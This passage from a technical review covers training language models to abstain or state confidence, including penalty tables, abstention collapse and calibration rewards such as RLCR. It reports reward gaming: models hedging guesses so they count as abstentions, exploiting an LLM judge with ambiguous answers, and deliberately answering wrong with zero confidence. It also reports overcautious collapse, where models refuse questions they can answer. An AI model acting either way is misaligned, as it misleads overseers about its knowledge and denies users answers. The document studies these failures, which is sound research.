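Medical exam questions depend more on recall. Without a penalty, Qwen3-1.7B answered about half of the MedMCQA questions correctly. With a penalty of 1, it answered 54% of the questions and got 59% of those right. With a penalty of 5, it answered only 7% and got 87% of those right. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 99.6%, which is close to the best it could do, because none of the medical models reached the 91% accuracy on answered questions that this penalty requires. The pattern also held on MedQA, which has much longer questions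 that the models had not trained on.

This experiment also separates the effects of training and prompting more clearly than the earlier test of leading models. Before penalty training, raising the stated penalty from 1 to 5 changed the same model's abstention rate from 6.6% to 5.9%.

### Scoring each model under every penalty

If the penalty in training sets a model's policy, each model should do best when it is scored with the penalty it was trained on. On the logic puzzles, the model trained without a penalty scored 0.837 when errors had no penalty. At a penalty of 20, it scored −2.36, while the model trained with λ=10 scored 0.559. The best model for each penalty was usually the one trained with that penalty or a neighboring one. The next table gives all the scores on MATH, in points per problem.

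| Penalty in training | Scored at 0 | Scored at 1 | Scored at 2 | Scored at 5 | Scored at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.890 | 0.781 | 0.671 | 0.344 | −0.202 |
| 1 | 0.883 | 0.818 | 0.753 | 0.558 | 0.233 |
| 2 | 0.868 | 0.809 | 0.749 | 0.571 | 0.273 |
| 5 | 0.841 | 0.785 | 0.729 | 0.561 | 0.282 |
| 10 | 0.640 | 0.615 | 0.591 | 0.516 | 0.392 |

The matching model scores highest at penalties of 0, 1 and 10. At 2 and 5, the model trained with the next lower penalty scores higher by 0.004 and 0.010 points, which may be noise. Mohamadi and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint using these same problems, so all the scores are probably a little high.

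Too much caution can also lower a model's score more than too little. With an error penalty of 2, the λ=10 model scores 0.591 and the model that always answers scores 0.671.

### Asking again after an abstention

A model can try again when it abstains, but a wrong answer usually looks like any other answer, so it doesn't prompt a retry. Mohamadi and colleagues had the λ=1 puzzle model attempt a puzzle again whenever it abstained, up to 64 times, and took its first answer. This raised accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5% and cut abstention from 19.5% to 0.5%. The always-answering model stayed at about 85% because it never abstained, so it never retried.

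That comparison gives the cautious model more computing time. When the always-answering model also produced up to 64 responses and was scored on its most common answer, it reached 88% accuracy. The cautious model still did better, with an error rate of about 7% after retrying.

Retrying works here because the model's attempts vary. When retrying turned an abstention into an answer, the answer was correct roughly four-fifths of the time, so the model had often abstained because one line of reasoning failed, even though it could solve the puzzle. Retrying wouldn't help with a fact the model has never seen, such as someone's birthday, even with 64 more tries.

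Errors also rose, from about 3% to 7%. The 15-point gain in correct answers outweighs this 4-point rise only if the penalty per error is below about 3.75. At a penalty of 10, the model would score better by keeping its first abstention.

On MATH, the gain was smaller. With up to 16 attempts per problem, the λ=1 model got 90.3% correct, compared with 91.1% for a vote among 16 responses from the always-answering model. But the λ=1 model needed only 1.43 attempts per problem on average.

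A related procedure passes the question along a chain of models, from the one trained at a penalty of 10 to the unpenalized one, and stops when one answers instead of abstaining. On the puzzles it reached 88.1% accuracy with 2.2 queries on average. Ending with the unpenalized model reintroduces guessing. On MATH, leaving that model out lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 88.5% and errors from 10.0% to 6.9%.

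### Varying the reward for abstaining

Jha and colleagues kept the rewards for correct and wrong answers at +1 and −1 and varied r, the reward for abstaining. This makes the threshold (1 + r)/2 and the equivalent error penalty (1 + r)/(1 − r). They trained two open models, Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, on MedMCQA with GRPO. The table gives their results in percent.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
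|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| +0.3 | 65 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Both models abstained more as the reward for abstaining rose, but Granite's abstention jumped from 7% to 78% with a single increase in the reward. A reward of 0 gives the same threshold as a penalty of 1. With that penalty, Qwen3-1.7B answered 54% of MedMCQA questions in the experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues. With a reward of 0, Granite answered about 21%, although its accuracy before training was only a few points lower. The threshold alone is therefore a poor predictor of how often a model will abstain.

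The test set had only about 100 questions, so a difference of a few points means little. Before training, Qwen scored 67.5% without the option to abstain. Its accuracy was lower after every run, even the one where it never abstained, so the reward for abstention can't be the whole reason for the loss.

On open-ended mathematics problems, the abstention reward alone did not get Granite to abstain. Before training, Granite declined 0.03% of these problems. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, it got 66% right and 34% wrong and abstained on none. Jha and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration, and the low starting rate supports their explanation. At 0.03%, only about one in 400 groups of eight responses would contain an abstention, so training has almost nothing to reinforce. On MedMCQA, where Granite initially abstained 6.6% of the time, about 42% of groups would contain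 one.

Jha and colleagues' remedy was to teach abstention by supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. One version replaced a random 30% of the answers in the fine-tuning data with "I don't know". With a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, Granite then declined 39% of the mathematics problems, got 26% wrong and got 35% right. Jha and colleagues describe this as halving the untrained model's errors while lowering its accuracy by about ten points. Errors were 8 points lower than with reinforcement learning alone, and accuracy was 31 points lower.

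Relabeling only the questions the model had missed, as in R-Tuning, did no better. The model answered 21% of questions correctly and 34% incorrectly, and abstained on 44%. The relabeling had changed about 60% of the fine-tuning answers to "I don't know", and Jha and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't recover from this.

### A direct test of the threshold

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the formula by first measuring a model's success rate, then choosing penalties based on it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered about 70% of a set of problems correctly, so answering and abstaining should earn the same expected reward at a penalty of 2.34. At a quarter and four-fifths of that penalty, the model kept answering and abstained 1% to 3% of the time after 100 training steps.

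At 1.25 times the critical penalty, abstaining should have earned more reward than answering at the start of training, but the model still answered 94% of the problems. Its accuracy on the problems it answered passed the new threshold of 75% within 40 steps. A fixed penalty discourages answering less as a model improves, so a threshold calculated from the untrained model can be out of date within a few dozen steps. Part of the rise in accuracy may have come from abstaining on hard problems.

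At four times the critical penalty, answering is worthwhile only above 90% accuracy, and the model reached 77% to 80%. It abstained even on problems it had always solved before training. In the runs below the critical penalty, it kept answering most of the problems where its chance of success was below the threshold. In both cases, the model seems to have responded to its average success rate, whereas the best policy requires judging each problem separately. The models trained with Reinforced Hesitation did distinguish easy puzzles from hard ones, but they trained for about three times as many steps.

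### Does one penalty suit every use?

Kalai and colleagues argue that no fixed penalty for wrong answers is right everywhere, because an invented expansion of an acronym usually does little harm, while a wrong load limit for an elevator could kill someone. A penalty of 1, as in TruthRL, sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50% for both questions. Chow's rule allows the penalty for rejection to vary from case to case, but a developer would have to know how harmful each error is when assigning rewards.

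Pan and colleagues also object to a fixed threshold because questions differ in difficulty. They propose rewarding an abstention with 1 if all attempts at a question fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. For a success rate p, abstaining then earns 1 − 2p and answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so abstaining still earns more exactly when p is below 50%. The change doubles the gap in reward between the better and worse response, which may help training, but it leaves the threshold unchanged. A difference in how harmful errors are would be a reason to move the threshold, but a difference in difficulty is not, because p already accounts for it.

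A poorly chosen penalty may still be much better than none. On MATH, the λ=1 model scored 0.007 points lower than the unpenalized model when errors carried no penalty. It scored higher at every other penalty, with a lead of 0.435 points when the penalty was 10. But the λ=10 model's results show that this holds only for a moderate training penalty. Developers can also train a separate model for each level of risk, as Mohamadi and colleagues did. Each of their small medical models took only 22 to 33 hours of GPU time, but a large model would take far more.

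A more ambitious approach is to state the penalty in each prompt during training, so that a single model learns to adapt to it. Early attempts went badly. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training with a random threshold for each question, but neither abstention nor errors then changed with the threshold in the prompt. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on MATH with penalties from 0 to 10, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 for the separately trained models. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average penalty, did slightly better than the model trained to adapt.

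*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* traces the first of these failures to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If four of eight responses are right and four are wrong, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Without the division, a penalty of 9 would give advantages of +5 and −5. Only groups that include correct answers, errors and abstentions preserve some of the effect of a higher penalty, and such groups were rare.

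This can't explain the weak result on MATH, because Mohamadi and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, which already omits the division. The newer method also shrinks all the rewards for high-threshold questions as training proceeds, so that their large penalties don't outweigh the rewards for other questions. This doesn't change a question's threshold, because all of its rewards are multiplied by the same positive number. The newer method's training was also longer, with about four times as many prompts. It isn't clear which of these differences mattered most.

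With these changes, one 4-billion-parameter model did adapt. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, its average abstention rate on eight benchmarks went from about 19% to 49% and its conditional accuracy from about 68% to 81%. It lost little ability. With a threshold of zero, it answered 57.4% of all questions correctly, compared with 58.2% after ordinary RLVR.

The average of 81% is below the 90% requested, mostly because of a few benchmarks. On GSM8K, conditional accuracy never fell below the requested level. SimpleQA-Verified consists of short factual questions, and the model could answer about 5% of them. Its conditional accuracy there was 38 percentage points below the requested level on average, and it would have scored higher by never answering. A version with 30 billion parameters fell short by 37 points.

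## Why do some models paid to abstain stop answering altogether?

When a model knows the answers to about 5% of a set of questions but can't tell which ones, even a small error penalty makes never answering the best policy. In abstention collapse, a model trained with an error penalty declines even the questions it can answer. Collapse can happen within a few training steps, and the reward then gives the model almost no incentive to start answering again.

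### Groups with no correct answer

Suppose a group of eight responses has six wrong answers and two abstentions. Under the ternary reward with a penalty of 1, the mean reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each abstention therefore gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. A binary reward would give all eight an advantage of zero.

The size of the penalty makes no difference, as in any group with only two different rewards. Even a tiny reward for abstaining, with no penalty, produces the same advantages.

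A group with six correct answers and two abstentions has the opposite effect, because each abstention gets an advantage of −1.73. Whether the model becomes more inclined to abstain overall depends on which kind of group is more common. *KARL* sampled eight responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Most of the groups that affect abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions, probably because the untrained models already abstained more often on questions they couldn't answer.

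The increase in abstention can spread to other kinds of questions, as can the loss of abstention under a binary reward. After training with a ternary reward on factual questions, Llama abstained on 28.1% of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, up from 2.1%. Its accuracy there fell from 64.3% to 53.4%. On GSM8K, however, abstention rose only from 0.5% to 3.0%, and accuracy improved slightly.

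Even a small reward for abstaining can make a model stop answering. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When abstaining also earned 0, the model answered 49.3% of the questions correctly and abstained on 1.7%. When abstaining earned 0.05, it abstained on 99.9% and got none right. At that reward, abstaining is the better choice only when the chance of answering correctly is below 5%, and the policy learned without the reward would have earned about ten times as much.

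The same rewards for abstaining did not make a model stop answering altogether if it had first learned to search by training on 5,000 examples from a stronger model. With a reward of 0.2 for abstaining, that model answered 48.8% of questions correctly and abstained on 23.9%. The examples probably helped because they made correct answers more common in the groups sampled early in training.

### The ternary reward on NaturalQuestions

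The *KARL* experiments compared rewards on 19,200 training questions from NaturalQuestions. The table gives the results in percent and includes the paper's own method, also called KARL. The last column is the score per 100 questions at a penalty of 1.

| Model and training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | −16.6 |
| Llama, binary | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 12.6 |
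| Llama, ternary | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 23.4 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| Qwen, none | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 | −21.5 |
| Qwen, binary | 37.0 | 0.0 | 63.0 | −26.0 |
| Qwen, ternary | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3 | 49.5 | 24.2 | 2.1 |

The ternary reward left both models with fewer correct answers than before training, while the binary reward raised accuracy by 14 to 18 points. *KARL* calls the early shift toward abstaining the "abstention trap". It was worst when the batch size was 64: the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning. With a fixed number of questions, smaller batches mean more updates, each based on less data, which may be why the trap was less severe with larger batches.

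Heavy abstention alone doesn't show that training has failed. After ternary training, Qwen abstained on 83% of the questions, yet with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers it scored higher than the version trained with KARL. The KARL version gave 14.4 more correct answers and 19.1 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so its additional answers were right only 43% of the time, below the 50% needed to break even. For Llama, the KARL version's additional answers were right 60% of the time, so the ternary-trained version had become too cautious even under the reward it was trained on.

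### Why the pull back toward answering disappears

*Abstention as an Action* explains why the KL term doesn't prevent collapse. It treats each response as a decision to answer or abstain, followed by the content of any answer. Let a be the probability that the model answers, and let v = log(a/(1 − a)) be the log-odds of answering, which training adjusts. Answering earns an average reward of m = (1 + λ)p − λ, as before, and abstaining earns 0.

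A small change in v changes a by a(1 − a) times as much. The average reward therefore changes with v at the rate

a(1 − a)m

and the KL divergence changes at the rate

a(1 − a)(v − v₀)

where v₀ is the value before training. With a KL coefficient of β, the total push on v is

a(1 − a)[m − β(v − v₀)]

The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.001 when it answers 0.1% of the time. This factor scales the gradients from both the reward and the KL term, so both shrink as the model approaches total abstention.

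If a model gets a question right 95% of the time and the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, answering earns 0.8 on average, so training should encourage it. But the push toward answering falls from 0.2 when the model answers half the time to 0.0008 when it answers once in a thousand attempts. The KL term barely helps. If the model initially answered 90% of the time, v has fallen from 2.2 to −6.9 by that point, and with β at 0.001 this adds only 0.009 to the 0.8 in the brackets.

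The KL penalty for total abstention is also limited. For the same model, the divergence is −log 0.1, or about 2.3, and multiplying by β reduces the penalty to 0.0023 points per question. An entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, shrinks by nearly the same factor, so it doesn't help either. The reverse KL divergence, which swaps the roles of the two models, would work better. It grows without limit as the model stops answering, so it would keep the answer rate above a floor proportional to β.

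The mean reward rises as the model collapses into always abstaining. In the earlier 100-question example with a penalty of 3, answering everything scores −24 and abstaining on everything scores 0, although answering only the 60 easy questions would score 48. The theory predicts that, under a basic policy-gradient method, the remaining loss will shrink roughly in inverse proportion to training time. The reward curve therefore rises quickly and then levels off, much as it does in successful training.

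### Conditions for collapse

A model can collapse only if answering every training question would lose points on average, which happens when its average success rate is below the confidence threshold. In the 100-question example, the average is 69%, so answering every question would lose points at a penalty of 3, where the threshold is 75%, but not at a penalty of 1.

The condition is easy to meet with hard factual questions. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer, covered more than 36 leading models at its launch in 2025, and only three of them scored above zero. The others lost points overall, even though they could choose which questions to answer.

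For a model to stop answering altogether, its decisions on different questions must also be linked. In the analysis, the model combines a general tendency to answer with a signal about the particular question, and that signal can shift the decision only by a limited amount. Losses on hard questions lower the general tendency, so the model also answers fewer easy ones. If training could adjust the decision for each question separately, the model would keep answering the easy ones.

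Finally, a model can learn to stop answering altogether only if it abstains during training. The paper proposes having the model always answer and report its confidence during training, and applying the threshold only afterward.

The researchers simulated a model with a 90% chance of success on half the questions and 20% on the rest. With a penalty of 4.5, which sets the threshold for answering at 82%, the model ended up answering no questions when it had to choose its more likely action. The best policy, given the strongest signal they tried, would have answered 46.9% of them. With a penalty of 1, the 55% average success rate was above the threshold, and the model didn't stop answering altogether.

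The theory also predicts that a model can recover from collapse. The few answers it still gives gradually shift toward questions it gets right, until answering earns a positive reward on average. But the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the shift required, so an ordinary training run may end long before the model recovers.

### How a penalty of 9 can become a penalty of 1

Dividing by the standard deviation can also move the confidence threshold. Once a model rarely answers, a group of eight usually contains at most one answer. If that answer is correct, its advantage is √7, or about +2.65. If it is wrong, its advantage is −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The average push toward answering is therefore proportional to

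p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

which is positive whenever p exceeds 50%. A developer who sets a penalty of 9 wants the model to answer only with more than 90% confidence, but training now encourages any answer with more than a 50% chance of being correct.

This holds only when the answer rate is well below one divided by the group size. When answers are more common, the division changes how strongly training encourages or discourages answering, but not the threshold between the two. On a question with a 70% chance of success, training at a penalty of 9 therefore discourages answering until answers become rare, then encourages it. If training could adjust the answer rate for each question separately, the rate would settle at a level that depends mainly on the group size.

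The researchers checked this by training a four-parameter decision rule on signals from Qwen2.5-1.5B, without changing the model. When answers were rare, the push was the same at every penalty they tried. Increasing the group size from 64 to 256 lowered the answer rate at which this began by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4.

Dr. GRPO omits the division, which keeps the intended penalty but doesn't prevent collapse. Mohamadi and colleagues used it to train the puzzle model that collapsed at a penalty of 20.

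Discarding groups with identical rewards, as DAPO does, doesn't help either. When the model answers 0.1% of the time, 99.2% of groups of eight responses contain only abstentions. Replacing those groups makes each update stronger but requires about 125 times as many responses, so the expected effect per response stays the same.

### Collapse in two language models

The paper's main experiment used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. About 80% of the training questions were hard, with success rates of 15% to 35%, and the rest were easy, with success rates of at least 90%. The penalty was 4.5. The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, one for "answer" and one for "refuse", and refusing ended the response. This let the researchers read the probability of answering directly instead of estimating it from samples.

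The researchers repeated the run three times with different random seeds. On 500 easy questions held out from training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% of these questions right, so it hadn't forgotten the answers.

A control run removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the KL term. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 throughout for all three seeds. The losses on hard questions had therefore caused the model to stop answering easy ones.

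The researchers also measured the gradients, which set the size of each update, at the end of training. In the collapsed models, the reward gradient was zero and the KL gradient was less than a billionth, while the reward gradient in the control was 108.

A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps, although this model started out more cautious. Given the option to abstain, it initially answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. Its median probability of answering easy questions stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, then recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943 and later reached 1.0. The mean reached only 0.65, so the model still left many easy questions unanswered. In the control run, the median rose to 0.93 within the first ten steps.

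These experiments provide strong evidence for the mechanism, but the researchers chose the mix of questions to make collapse likely. Both models come from one family, and they had to choose whether to abstain at the first token, whereas in ordinary training a model can abstain in its own words or after reasoning. The proof also doesn't cover a full language model that uses the same parameters for answers and refusals.

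Bottman and Oblomkov note that excessive abstention can be temporary or permanent. It was temporary on easy puzzles in the model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with a penalty of 10.

### Rewards that adapt to the model

Three methods make the incentive to abstain depend on how often the model succeeds. The table gives the confidence threshold each implies, assuming a group of eight for all but AWA-RL, whose threshold doesn't depend on group size. The calculation for KARL uses the average GRPO advantage.

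| Method | Incentive to abstain | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ternary reward | Fixed reward of 0, with a penalty of 1 for errors | 50% |
| TIAR | Ternary reward, plus an adjustment to the advantage | 50% |
| KARL | +1 if no response in the group is correct, otherwise −1 | 22% if seven responses answer, 50% if one does |
| AWA-RL | 1 − p^γ before a correction for the batch | 25% when γ is 0.2 |

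KARL's reward counts a question as solvable if at least one response in the group is correct. Abstaining on a solvable question earns −1, the same as a wrong answer. This strongly encourages the model to attempt questions it sometimes gets right, provided that most of the group answers. As more responses abstain, the group is less likely to contain a correct answer, so the model needs a higher accuracy for answering to earn more than abstaining.

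The reward does not weaken the push toward abstaining in groups without a correct answer, where two abstentions would still get +1.73 each. *KARL* therefore splits training into two stages. In the first, half of the questions have a binary reward, under which such groups have no effect. In the second, all questions have the adaptive reward.

The first stage seems to matter more than the lower threshold. Without the first stage, Llama got 36.0% right, 14.0% wrong and abstained on 50.0%, much like the ternary-trained version. But when the first stage used only binary rewards, the model stopped abstaining entirely, and the second stage couldn't restore abstention because there were no abstentions left to reinforce.

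The difficulty of the training questions also matters. When Llama could already answer about 90% of them, it learned to abstain on only 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong. When it could answer only about 10%, it still answered 43.0% of the test questions correctly and abstained on 38.6%, so the two stages can prevent collapse even when the training questions are very hard. Llama abstained more, on 56.8% of the questions, with groups of four responses instead of eight. This may be because a smaller group more often misses the one correct answer that makes a question count as solvable.

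Pan and colleagues first tried the variable abstention reward described earlier, 1 − 2p, where p is the share of attempted answers that are correct. On hard questions, this raises the group's average reward, which lowers the advantage of a rare correct answer. Accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with the ternary reward. Their final method, TIAR, calculates the ternary advantages, then adds 1 − 2p only to the advantages of abstentions.

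TIAR's addition has the same sign as the advantage it modifies, so the threshold remains 50%. In a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, it raises the abstention advantage from +1.73 to +2.73. TIAR therefore strengthens the incentive to abstain, to which *KARL* attributes collapse, but it also discourages abstention more strongly on questions the model usually gets right. The addition has no effect when every response in the group abstains.

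In single runs of 20 steps, TIAR beat the ternary reward on only 17 of 31 test sets in abstention F1, which combines how many unanswerable questions a model declines with how often its abstentions are justified. Multiplying the adjustment by 0.3 gave much worse results than leaving it out or applying it in full, which suggests that results vary widely between runs by chance.

**AWA-RL.** Zhang and colleagues measure the success rate p on each question before training with abstention rewards. Abstaining then earns 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1, and a wrong answer earns 0. If the success rate hasn't changed since that measurement, answering is better when

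p > 1 − p^γ

The checker rewards actual correct answers, so answering earns p on average, not p^γ. Comparing p with 1 − p^γ puts the threshold at 50% when γ is 1, 38% when γ is 0.5 and 25% when γ is 0.2. The paper instead compares p^γ with 1 − p^γ, which would put the threshold at about 3% when γ is 0.2.

AWA-RL also adjusts the reward for abstaining based on the abstention rate across the whole batch. If the model abstains much more than expected from its measured success rates, this reward falls, approaching −1 as the abstention rate nears 100%. A wrong answer then earns more than an abstention, so even failed attempts encourage the model to answer again. The correction has to take effect before every response in a group is an abstention.

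With γ at 0.2, the model without initial search training answered 45.9% of the questions correctly and abstained on 24.6%, whereas a fixed abstention reward of 0.05 had caused collapse. The model also remained stable with γ at 1, which sets a much higher threshold than 5%. The batch correction is a likely explanation for this stability, since a low threshold cannot account for it.

With initial search training, AWA-RL got 52.9% right and 27.9% wrong. A fixed abstention reward of 0.2 resulted in 48.8% right and 27.3% wrong, so adapting the reward raised accuracy by about four points with nearly the same error rate.

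### Why TruthRL's models kept answering

The TruthRL experiment used the same ternary reward and two of the same models as *KARL*, but neither model stopped answering altogether. *Abstention as an Action* suggests that TruthRL's training questions may not have met the first condition, because retrieved documents made answering worthwhile on average.

The models' accuracy before training is consistent with this. With retrieval, 53% of Llama's answers on CRAG and 56% of Qwen's were correct, just above the 50% threshold. In the *KARL* experiments, which had no retrieval, 41% of Llama's answers on NaturalQuestions and 34% of Qwen's were correct.

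Average success can't fully explain why some models stop answering. When Wei and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining to 0.5, the threshold rose to 75%, well above Llama's success rate, but the model still answered about two-thirds of the questions. The retrieved documents may have helped it recognize which questions it could answer, which would weaken the link between easy and hard questions. This is a conjecture, because no experiment has varied retrieval while keeping average success constant.

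Dividing by the standard deviation can make any penalty act like a penalty of 1, so it doesn't change the threshold when the penalty is already 1. TruthRL's success with that penalty therefore doesn't show that GRPO would work equally well with a penalty of 9.

### What to log during training

Before training, a developer can compare the model's average success rate with the confidence threshold. If the average is lower, the model may collapse into always abstaining, and the mean reward won't show whether it has. The next table lists more useful measurements, most of them tracked in the collapse experiments.

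| Measurement | Pattern in a collapse |
|---|---|
| Coverage on questions the model could answer before training | Falls along with coverage on hard questions |
| Accuracy on those questions when the model must answer | Stays high |
| Share of groups in which every response abstains | Approaches 100% |
| Reward gradient and KL gradient | Both approach zero |
| Mean reward | Rises from below zero and levels off near zero |

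Small gradients can also mean that training has succeeded, so they indicate collapse only when coverage on easy questions is low. Measurements need to be frequent from the start because both Qwen models collapsed within ten steps. A control run without the reward signal from hard questions can then show whether those questions caused the collapse.

Coverage measurements are also only as reliable as the method for detecting abstentions. *KARL* reports that when a language model judged responses as correct, wrong or abstaining, training encouraged ambiguous responses that could be judged correct if they contained the answer and abstaining if they didn't. The researchers therefore checked for phrases such as "I don't know" first and sent only the rest to the judge.

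That rule also has a loophole, since a model can guess and still be counted as abstaining. In one of the paper's examples, the ternary-trained model was asked what would happen after farmers drove away the local hawks. It answered that there would probably be more chickens but added that it didn't know the exact outcome. The expected answer was more mice and rats. Because the response counted as an abstention, the ternary reward would not penalize a wrong guess like this.

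## Can a model be trained to report its confidence instead of abstaining?

Hedged guesses can exploit the reward only when abstentions have their own reward value. Another design removes that separate value and has the model answer every question during training and state the probability that its answer is right. After deployment, a separate program withholds any answer whose stated probability is below a chosen threshold.

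The user still sees "I don't know" when the model's confidence is below a threshold, but the developer can move that threshold without retraining. The same model could answer questions about acronyms at 50% confidence and require 99% for questions about elevator load limits. The design also removes the usual cause of abstention collapse, since training never offers refusal as a separate choice. It works only if the stated probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, which a binary reward does not encourage.

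### A reward for honest confidence

Most later work on this design builds on RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed. Let z be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let c be the stated confidence. The reward is

z − (c − z)²

The squared gap is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. At a stated confidence of 90%, a correct answer receives a reward of 0.99 and a wrong answer receives −0.81. At 10%, a correct answer receives 0.19 and a wrong answer receives −0.01.

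If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the average reward is

p[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)²

The last term is zero when c equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model gets the highest average reward by reporting its confidence honestly. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. A model with a 70% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.49 if it states 70%, 0.45 if it states 50% and 0.40 if it states 100%. Squaring the gap between c and z matters because, if the penalty were the plain gap, the model would lose 0.42 on average by stating 70% and only 0.30 by stating 100%.

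An honest model earns p² on average, which rises with p, so more accurate answers still earn more reward. Guessing also still earns more than abstaining, because the checker counts "I don't know" as wrong. Abstaining therefore earns at most 0, while a birthday guess with an honest confidence of 1 in 365 earns slightly more than 0. The model keeps guessing, but it states a confidence of 0.3%, so almost any confidence threshold will filter out the guess.

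RLCR's reward is closely related to the ternary one. Suppose the developer draws a threshold t at random for each question, with low thresholds more likely than high ones (a density of 2(1 − t)), and counts the answer only if c is above t. Under the ternary reward, a wrong answer that counts earns −t/(1 − t). Averaged over all thresholds, a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c², as in RLCR.

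*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* proves more generally that other weightings of the thresholds also make honest reporting optimal. Weighting all thresholds equally gives a reward of c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, which punishes confident errors more heavily. In most of the paper's experiments, giving high thresholds more weight made models less overconfident.

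### How a confidence score can reward wrong answers

For a given answer, a proper scoring rule gives the model the highest expected reward when it reports its actual confidence. But the model also chooses the answer, so it can make a perfect forecast by deliberately answering wrong and stating a confidence of zero. The table shows what an honest attempt earns on average under four rewards. The deliberately wrong answer earns 0 under each of them.

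| Chance of being right | Confidence score alone | Correctness + confidence score (RLCR) | Correctness + twice the confidence score | Correctness + logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

If the confidence score is the only reward, a deliberately wrong answer scores better than any honest attempt that isn't certain to succeed. Doubling the weight of the confidence score makes a deliberately wrong answer the better choice when an honest attempt has less than a 50% chance of success.

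The logarithmic score is also proper, but it has no lower limit. It gives ln(c) for a correct answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. With a stated confidence of 1%, a correct answer receives 1 for correctness plus ln(0.01), a total of −3.6, while a wrong answer loses only 0.01. When a model has less than a 65% chance of success, it can therefore expect a higher reward from a deliberately wrong answer with near-zero confidence than from its best attempt with an honest confidence. Damani and colleagues require a bounded score for this reason.

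These incentives have affected real training runs. *On the effectiveness of reward functions* trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with Dr. GRPO on a version of HotpotQA that removes two source paragraphs at random. Easy questions kept both paragraphs needed to answer them, medium questions lost one and hard questions lost both. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
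| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| RLCR | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness + twice the confidence score | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness + logarithmic score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Confidence score alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Doubling the confidence score made the model lose about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as expected from the arithmetic. Some models ended up writing "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is another form of abstention collapse.

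Doubling the confidence score barely changed accuracy on the mathematics problems in BigMath, but on DeepMath-103K, another mathematics set, both this reward and the logarithmic one reduced accuracy to almost zero. Shrinking the logarithmic term to about a fifth of its size prevented this drop in practice. With that weight, a correct answer earns more than a wrong one at any stated confidence above about 0.5%.

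However, removing the incentive to sabotage doesn't guarantee good training. The reward that weights all thresholds equally never favors a wrong answer, but on DeepMath-103K it brought accuracy on easy questions down to 33%, compared with 53% for a reward for correctness alone.

### Why correctness may need extra weight

RLCR's reward doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones when the stated confidence is zero. A correct answer earns 1 − 1 = 0, and a wrong answer also earns 0. If all eight responses in a group state zero confidence and one is correct, all eight earn 0 and the group provides no training signal.

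Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, the paper with the collapse experiments, therefore multiply the correctness term by a weight α. For a stated confidence c, raising the chance of a correct answer then changes the average reward at the rate

α − 1 + 2c

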